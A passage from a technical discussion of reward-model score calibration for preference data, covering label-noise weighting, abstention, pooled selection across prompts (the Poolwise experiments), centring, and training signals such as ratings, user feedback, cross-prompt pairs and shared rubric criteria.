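u = log( q / (1 − q) ) + log( g⁺ / g⁻ )

Random flips reduced the preference for the first response from 95 percent to 86 percent. To restore it, labels for the first response would need about 3.1 times the weight of labels for the second. The method can't calculate this ratio directly because η is unknown. Instead, it translates each prompt from English to Chinese and back, then looks for weights that keep the policy's preference between the two responses the same for both versions of the prompt.

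This avoids the need for a clean set of labels. On summaries and dialogue with randomly flipped labels, the improvements over other forms of DPO were larger at medium and high noise rates. But if a reward model gives hedged answers low scores under every wording of a prompt, its wrong labels will be consistent, and a consistency test will give little reason to reduce their weight.

### Repairing the labels and what it costs

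**Calibrating each domain separately** would fix the miscalibration in the two groups if they matched domains the developer could identify, such as factual questions and poems. The developer would collect human preferences on held-out pairs in each domain and fit a temperature to each. With 400 labelled pairs and a preference rate near 80 percent, the standard error of the rate is 2 percentage points. Twenty domains of that size would need 8,000 labels, and more if the developer wanted to check small and large score gaps separately.

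Even then, an average within a domain can hide the same problem. Arithmetic and geometry, for example, might need different temperatures, but splitting mathematics further would require more labels. Temperatures also don't change the zero point of the scores, so they don't help a filter that uses the rejected response's score.

**Per-prompt quantiles** depend on neither the zero point nor the unit of the scores. A developer could sample 16 responses to every prompt and pair the highest-scoring one with the one ranked twelfth. Any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores on a prompt leaves this choice unchanged. However, this method requires extra sampling and discards the score gap, which is a sign of how reliable a pair is. A prompt with 16 nearly identical responses contributes a pair just as a prompt with 16 very different ones does, even if noise determines the order of the nearly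 identical responses. Ranks also don't provide a probability for a soft label.

**Abstention** discards pairs when the reward model is too uncertain to label them. *RewardUQ* gives each response a confidence interval around its score and treats a pair as uncertain if their intervals overlap. In its ensembles, an interval's width depends on how much the members' scores differ. No method for estimating uncertainty was consistently best, and the starting model mattered a great deal. Methods that keep the language model frozen and train only small scoring heads did much better when they started from an existing reward model.

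Prompt offsets can cause unnecessary abstentions. Suppose three ensemble members score two responses at 1 and 0, 4 and 3, and −2 and −3. The gap is 1 for all three members, but each response's scores have a standard deviation of 3. The one-standard-deviation intervals, −2 to 4 and −3 to 3, overlap, so the developer would discard the pair even though the gap is the same for every member. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem with Eisenstein and colleagues' sum-to-zero penalty. Computing the uncertainty of the gap itself would remove the offsets exactly.

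Abstaining also discards data, probably most on prompts where the responses differ subtly. It cannot detect errors that all the ensemble members share. It also doesn't remove every contested pair, because the members can agree closely on a gap of 0.2, which implies that only 55 percent of people prefer the first response. A hard label would record this near-even split as a certain preference. *RewardUQ* did not test whether abstaining improves a policy after training.

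**Refitting thresholds each round** compensates for score gaps shrinking as the policy's responses become more alike. If the standard deviation of scores on a prompt falls from 1.04 to 0.36, requiring a gap of at least 1.5 between the best and worst of four responses keeps about 74 percent of prompts at first and about 2 percent later. Refitting the threshold to keep 74 percent every round would maintain the dataset's size but admit many pairs that noise has put in the wrong order.

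Choosing the new threshold by accuracy instead requires new human labels on the latest policy's responses, because smaller score gaps could reflect either smaller differences in quality or a retrained reward model whose scores have a different unit. Labeling 500 pairs would estimate an accuracy near 80 percent with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Checking five domains with the same precision would take 2,500 new labeled pairs each round.

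## Selecting across prompts and training for a common scale

Pooled selection keeps the highest-scored responses from a collection that spans many prompts. Benchmarks of same-prompt pairs cannot test it because they do not detect prompt offsets.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed the Poolwise protocol to test selection across prompts. It takes a pool of responses with quality labels, keeps a fixed fraction with the highest reward model scores, and reports the average label of the kept set. It reports within-prompt accuracy separately.

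The main pool comes from HelpSteer's validation data, which has 378 prompts with four responses each. One annotator rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. Keeping 30 percent leaves 454 responses. Their average rating is 2.83 if they are chosen at random and 3.73, the maximum possible, if the highest-rated responses are chosen. Sets selected by six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged 3.20 to 3.33, which is roughly 40 to 55 percent of the possible gain over random selection.

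Most of the shortfall came from taking too many responses from some prompts and too few from others. The researchers kept each model's order within every prompt and used the ratings to choose how many responses to take from each. This raised the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points, and also correcting the order within prompts added only 0.04 to 0.06. Both steps use the ratings with hindsight, so some of the improvement comes from chance variation in a single annotator's ratings.

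### Scores differ more between prompts than ratings do

On HelpSteer2, the between-prompt share was 34 to 64 percent for the six reward models. For the human ratings it was −1 percent, which is effectively zero because the estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance. On the original HelpSteer, 18 reward models and judges had shares of 45 to 65 percent, compared with 26 percent for the ratings. Noise in the ratings lowers the 26 percent figure. The corrected share would be 32 to 55 percent, depending on how reliable a single annotator is, so the gap between the models and the ratings on HelpSteer may be small.

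The undetermined prompt offset may be one cause, but it can't be the only one. Three of the six reward models were trained on ratings, which constrain the offset, and their shares on HelpSteer2 were still 34, 51 and 57 percent. Generative judges also had large shares on HelpSteer2: 46 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, 50 percent for its Claude Haiku 5.5, and 32 to 50 percent for three open judges.

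Pairwise training seems to increase the share. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, the share was around 33 percent with a regression loss on the ratings and mostly above 50 percent with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Another cause is that responses to one prompt resemble each other in subject, length and format. The shares stayed large even when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same instruction, "Please respond."

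Scores with a large share can still be suitable for pooled selection. Squaring a set of positive scores changes the share, but the same responses still have the highest scores.

### Subtracting prompt means

If the extra variation between prompts were only noise, removing it should improve the kept set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by centring the scores. They generated twelve reference responses to each HelpSteer prompt, six from each of two small language models, and subtracted the mean score of those references from each candidate's score. Centring preserves the order of candidates within each prompt.

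| Reward model | Learned from | Kept responses replaced | Average rating of those added | Average rating of those removed | Change in kept set's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairs | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | pairs | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | pairs | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
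| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

Centring lowered the average rating of every selection. The change equals the fraction of responses replaced times the average rating of the added responses minus that of the removed ones, so for the first model it is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. For four of the six models, the added responses were worse on average than a random draw from the pool. Centring can replace a good response whose references are also good with a mediocre response whose references are even weaker. The centred selections included 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated candidates.

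The result held whether the researchers kept 10 percent or 70 percent of the pool, and it mostly held for other tasks. On news summaries, labelled by how many of the important facts they contain, centring lowered the average for five of six models, and the loss was statistically clear for four. On prompts with instructions that a program can check, centring reduced the share of kept responses that followed every instruction by 6 to 11 percentage points. With the two Claude judges, the losses on HelpSteer were 0.10 and 0.22 rating points.

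Subtracting only part of the mean did not help. The researchers used half of the prompts to choose the best fraction to subtract, and that fraction was zero for nearly every model.

HelpSteer2 should be the most favourable case for centring, because its ratings have almost no prompt-level component. Each prompt there has only two responses, and the researchers centred each score by subtracting the other response's score. This removes the prompt's offset but adds the other response's variation. If scores have variance a between prompts and w within them, a raw score has variance a + w and a centred score has variance 2w. If quality has no prompt-level component, centring strengthens the correlation with the ratings only when a is larger than w, which means that more than half of the raw score variance is between prompts.

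The measurements roughly follow this rule. Centring raised the correlation slightly for five of seven models. The largest drop, from 0.50 to 0.43, was for the model with the smallest share. Centring also reduced the fraction of kept responses that annotators had rated below the other response to the same prompt, from 21–27 percent to 10–18 percent, but it did not raise the average rating of the kept set for any model.

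### How an undetermined offset can carry information

Pairwise training leaves the offset undetermined, but the offsets a network ends up with need not be random.

When a reward model learns from comparisons within prompts to score a feature higher, prompts whose responses often have that feature also get higher average scores. For example, if the feature is correctness, the mostly correct responses to an easy question will score higher on average than the mostly wrong responses to a hard one, even though no training pair compared the two groups. To remove this difference, the network would have to learn an extra function of the prompt that cancels it, and doing so would not lower the loss.

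Misleading features, such as the worked steps in bad mathematics answers, transfer in the same way, so one has to measure whether the useful part or the misleading part is larger.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared each prompt's mean score on half of its responses with its mean rating on the other half, so that any correlation would reflect the prompt rather than the particular responses. On HelpSteer the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31, not far below the 0.38 between the human ratings of the two halves. On Reddit posts, where votes served as the label, it was at most 0.09, compared with 0.54 for the votes themselves. Votes partly reflect how many people saw a post, which cannot be determined from the text. The offset was therefore informative about helpfulness ratings but almost useless for votes.

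The part that tracks ratings also depends on the prompt. On HelpSteer, each prompt's mean score correlated with its mean rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When one fixed instruction replaced all the prompts, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, even though most of the models still gave some groups of responses much higher scores than others.

### Training with correct, permuted and omitted means

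A controlled experiment tested whether supervising the mean score improves selection. For a group of n responses to one prompt, let eⱼ be the score minus the rating of response j. The regression loss splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σⱼ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σⱼ (eⱼ − ē)² + ē²

where ē is the average error. The first part depends only on differences within the prompt. The second is the squared difference between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating, and it is the part that fixes the zero point.

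Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a Qwen3 model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One used the correct mean ratings, one used mean ratings shuffled among the prompts, and one left out the second part of the loss. Everything else was the same, and they trained each version with five random seeds. The table shows results on 1,123 new prompts when 30 percent of responses are kept.

| Model size | Mean target | Average rating of kept set | Within-prompt accuracy |
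|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | permuted | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | permuted | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the version without a mean target ordered the most pairs correctly but selected a worse set than the version with correct means. The difference in accuracy was under one percentage point, but at 1.7 billion parameters the version with correct means achieved 52 percent of the available gain over random selection, compared with 39 percent for the version without a mean target. The version with correct means selected the better set with every seed.

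A developer who picks a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt can therefore pick the wrong one for pooled selection, though the loss may be small. Among nine released models and judges, choosing by the quality of the kept set instead gained 0.04 points on new prompts. The gain disappeared when the researchers excluded prompts whose four responses all had the same rating, which are useful only for comparisons across prompts.

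Centring the trained models, which had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on HelpSteer2 pairs, gives the clearest evidence about undetermined offsets. The omitted-mean version's training loss does not constrain the offset, yet removing the offset lowered the average rating of its kept set from 3.18 to 3.02. For the permuted version, which had learned wrong means, the average fell by only 0.07.

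The experiments are limited because the targets are the opinions of particular annotators, and the two HelpSteer datasets used different annotators and instructions. For most models, the HelpSteer threshold admitted 46 to 60 percent of HelpSteer2, but those responses were not necessarily bad. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the larger HelpSteer2 selection had an average rating of 3.32 to 3.34, at least as high as that of the original 30 percent of HelpSteer. With DPA, however, 8 percent of the admitted responses were rated below 2, compared with under 2 percent in the original selection.

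Better selection has also not been shown to improve a policy. The researchers used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on each of two datasets, one chosen by raw scores and the other by centred scores. The datasets shared less than half of their responses, but both resulting policies won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons against the starting model. The test was weak because the two judges usually changed their verdict when the order of the responses was reversed, so it does not show whether one dataset was better than the other.

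The highest-rated responses may not make the best training data. Selecting by raw score favours prompts on which the responses are already good, and a policy may have more to learn from other prompts.

### Good overall agreement and poor choices

The opposite failure also occurs, in which scores correlate with labels across a whole dataset but less so among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all responses, the scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, which a developer might consider adequate. Subtracting each prompt's mean from both the scores and the labels reduced the correlation to 0.27.

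In best-of-4 selection, recovery is the improvement over a random choice divided by the improvement a perfect choice would give. The judge had a recovery of 21 percent and picked the best response 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

About 74 percent of the variation in scores and 81 percent of the variation in labels lay between prompts. If S and O are these two shares, the overall correlation splits into

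√(S·O) · r_between + √((1 − S)(1 − O)) · r_within

The second term is about 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06. So roughly 0.41 of the overall 0.47 comes from agreement about which prompts have better responses, and best-of-n cannot use that agreement.

The judge used only about 20 different scores, so 67 percent of same-prompt pairs tied. Landesberg then showed the judge both responses at once and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21 to 61 percent and ties fell from 60 to 4 percent. The set included 500 easy pairs, which raised both recovery figures. In tests with four responses, pairwise judging did not always help.

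The Claude judges in the Poolwise experiments showed a similar pattern. They often gave tied scores to two responses to the same prompt, but their selections from the pool averaged 3.23 and 3.26, within the range of the reward models. Coarse scores can separate good prompts from bad ones while leaving similar responses tied. A developer who wants to use one set of scores both to compare responses to the same prompt and to select across prompts has to test each use.

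### What can fix the zero and the unit

Several kinds of training data make scores more comparable across prompts than same-prompt pairs do. The table summarises what each kind can determine in principle.

| Training signal | What fixes the zero | What fixes the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt pairs | nothing | the log-odds of preference on that prompt |
| Pairs with a strength of preference | nothing | partly, the stated strength |
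| Ratings of single responses | the rating scale | one step on the rating scale |
| Ordered levels of user satisfaction | the lowest level | one level, with all levels counted as equal steps |
| Pairs from different prompts | one shared constant, because the pairs link prompts together | log-odds of preference across all prompts |
| Yes-or-no criteria shared by all prompts | the average difficulty of the criteria | how sharply the criteria separate responses |

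### Ratings and graded preferences

HelpSteer2-Preference, a 2024 paper by Zhilin Wang and colleagues, compared regression on ratings with Bradley–Terry training on the same data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made a similar comparison and added pooled selection. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs, tested them on HelpSteer's validation prompts, and again kept 30 percent.

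| Training target | Average rating of kept set | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each response's rating | 3.222 | 68.1% |
| Only the difference between the two ratings | 3.162 | 65.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 3.042 | 66.8% |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 3.072 | 66.8% |
| 1 for the preferred response, 0 for the rejected one | 3.054 | 62.9% |

Training on ratings beat the Bradley–Terry loss by 0.18 points. The zero point seems to account for only about a third of that, because fitting the size of the rating difference (second row) beat the Bradley–Terry loss by 0.12 even though it also leaves the offset undetermined. A fixed unit may explain that 0.12 advantage, but the Bradley–Terry models also had different learning rates and trained for one pass through the data instead of two, so there may be other causes.

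Graded preferences should help with the unit. The margin version uses the loss

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

where m is the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. At a score gap of 2, the gradient is 0.12 when m is 0 and 0.50 when m is 2, so the gap keeps widening where annotators saw a large difference. The margin raised the average rating of the kept set by only 0.03, and results from different seeds overlapped. At 0.6 billion parameters the gain was 0.04. This fits the observation that Meta saw diminishing gains from its margin.

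The models in the last row were trained with a target of 1 for every preferred response and 0 for every rejected one, which fixes a zero and a unit by convention. Like the sum-to-zero penalty, this gives every pair the same midpoint. These models had a between-prompt share of 13 percent, the lowest of any 1.7-billion-parameter version, but they selected a much worse set than models trained on the actual ratings.

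The between-prompt share of HelpSteer2's ratings is close to zero, but average ratings still differ from pair to pair. A share of zero means that these averages vary no more than they would if responses had been grouped at random. Some pairs still contain two good responses and others two bad ones, and a common midpoint hides that difference.

Even these ratings may be somewhat relative. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, and the ratings have a slight negative correlation (−0.08), possibly because annotators rated the second response partly by contrast with the first.

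### Feedback from users

Chatbot users often reveal whether a response satisfied them, for example by pointing out a mistake. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used this feedback to train reward models without preference pairs. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages in WildChat into explicit rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement, explicit satisfaction, or no clear feedback. Removing the messages without clear feedback left about 186,000 labelled responses.

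They numbered the four remaining levels from 1 to 4 and trained the model to predict the probability that a response exceeds each of the first three. The score is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The training loss uses only the order of the levels, but the score counts each step between levels as one point. It therefore treats the step from rejection to correction as equal to the step from engagement to satisfaction, although the feedback does not show that they are.

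The zero point depends on when users choose to complain. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, about 82 percent gave no feedback, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels. With the corrections, a 4-billion-parameter model scored the refusal higher in 90.4 percent of the pairs where refusing was right, compared with 28.5 percent without them. The labels themselves had a prompt-level error, because frequent complaints about refusals lowered the scores of good responses to harmful requests.

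The 8-billion-parameter WildReward model scored 86.0 percent on RewardBench, below the 93.1 percent of a Skywork model of similar size. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, WildReward scored 69.7 percent and the Skywork model scored 49.3 percent. Peng and colleagues also report that WildReward's scores are significantly better than those of conventional reward models at predicting, across different conversations, whether users reacted positively.

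In the Poolwise test, this model selected a set averaging 3.24, no better than ordinary reward models, and centring lowered that average by 0.17. Training on a common scale of user satisfaction gave no visible advantage in selecting responses that HelpSteer's annotators found helpful. Because user satisfaction and annotators' ratings are different targets, the test does not measure how well the model learned its own scale.

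### Comparing responses to different prompts

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing comparisons. If annotators also compare responses to different prompts, the Bradley–Terry loss contains terms such as

−log σ( r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) )

and changing the offset of one prompt changes the loss. Once a chain of comparisons connects all the prompts, only one constant remains undetermined, as in a sports league.

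Sun and colleagues argue that cross-prompt pairs are also easier to label. Suppose annotators choose the better response with probability σ(β|q₁ − q₂|), where q is quality and β measures the annotators' skill. If quality has variance s² among responses to the same prompt, and prompts' average qualities have variance t², then the difference in quality between two responses has variance 2s² for a same-prompt pair and 2(s² + t²) for a cross-prompt pair. When β²s² = 1 and t² = s², annotators correctly label about 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs and about 72.5 percent of cross-prompt pairs.

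Sun and colleagues tested the idea using existing reward models, with added noise, as simulated annotators. They trained new reward models on 40,000 comparisons and used each one to choose the best of 500 responses. Cross-prompt training led to better choices across two datasets and six base models.

Cross-prompt training helped more when the two responses to a prompt were closer in quality. With the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt training worked much better. Cross-prompt pairs made little difference when the responses were the best and worst of the ten. Randomly chosen responses were about as similar in quality as the middle-ranked ones, so the benefit may be common in practice.

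These experiments measured choices within a prompt, so they show that cross-prompt pairs can improve ordering there, but not that the resulting scores work for pooled selection. They also don't test whether people can make cross-prompt comparisons, which is the main difficulty. A simulated annotator has a number for every response and can always compare a birthday poem with a proof, but a person first has to decide what "better" means. A perfect answer to a trivial request serves its user better than an incomplete proof of a hard theorem, but the proof may show far more skill. Unless the instructions define "better", two careful annotators can disagree without either making a mistake.

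The theory rules out this problem by assuming that every response to every prompt has a fixed quality on one scale. In the example above, cross-prompt pairs would lose their advantage in accuracy if β were about 30 percent lower for them than for same-prompt pairs. Simulated labels can't show whether this happens, but measuring how often people agree on cross-prompt pairs would.

The same objection applies to ratings, though less obviously. An annotator who gives a poem 4 and a proof 3 has also ranked the poem higher. Clear instructions, such as asking which response better meets its own user's request, would make both rating and comparing better defined. Responses to similar prompts should also be easier to compare, but linking distant subjects then requires a chain of such comparisons.

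### Criteria shared by all prompts

Educational testing solved a similar problem long ago. Students who take different exams can be placed on one scale if the exams share some questions. Item response theory uses a student's ability and a question's difficulty to model the chance that the student answers correctly. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to search results, with documents in place of students and yes-or-no criteria in place of questions.

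A language model first compares the documents found for each search query, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores θ. These scores have an arbitrary zero on each query. The language model then checks every document against the same five criteria, such as whether it is on the right topic and whether it directly answers the question. The probability that document i meets criterion c on query j is

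σ( γ_c ( τ_j θᵢ + α_j − β_c ) )

Here β_c is the difficulty of the criterion and γ_c is how sharply it separates documents. Both are the same for all queries. For each query j, α_j corrects the zero point and τ_j corrects the unit, giving a calibrated score of τ_j θᵢ + α_j. Because τ_j is positive, calibration never changes the order of documents within a query.

Suppose one document scores 0 on its query, another scores 2 on a different query, and each has a 50 percent chance of meeting the direct-answer criterion, whose difficulty is 0.71. Both must then have a calibrated score of 0.71. If τ is 1 on both queries, α is 0.71 on the first and −1.29 on the second.

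The fitted values of τ_j ranged from 0.86 at the 5th percentile to 2.72 at the 95th, so a one-point gap on one query could represent as much difference in relevance as a three-point gap on another. These values directly estimate how much the unit varies between queries, but for scores fitted to a language model's comparisons rather than scores from a discriminative reward model.

Schmidt and colleagues checked the calibrated scores against 7,080 grades from 46 people who saw neither the scores nor the existing labels. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's mean score and its mean human grade from 0.54 to 0.80. Across individual documents from all queries, the correlation rose from 0.64–0.69 to 0.75–0.83, depending on the dataset.

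Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had no such success when they tried to calibrate reward models with the scores of reference responses. They fitted

predicted rating = a + b₁ (r − μ) + b₂ μ

where μ is the mean score of a prompt's references, and found no clear improvement over raw scores on new prompts. Their formula uses the same three coefficients for every prompt, and μ comes from the reward model itself, so it can repeat the model's errors about a prompt. The criteria provide separate evidence about each query.

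A developer could replace θ with a reward model's scores and have a judge check several responses to each prompt against general criteria. Each criterion would have to be equally difficult to meet on every prompt. The search criteria all concern relevance, which has a similar meaning for most queries. A criterion such as "contains no factual errors" is much easier for a poem to meet than for a medical answer, so it would raise the calibrated scores of poems for a reason unrelated to their quality. Separate criteria for poems and medical answers would avoid this error, but the two groups would still need some criteria in common to share a scale.
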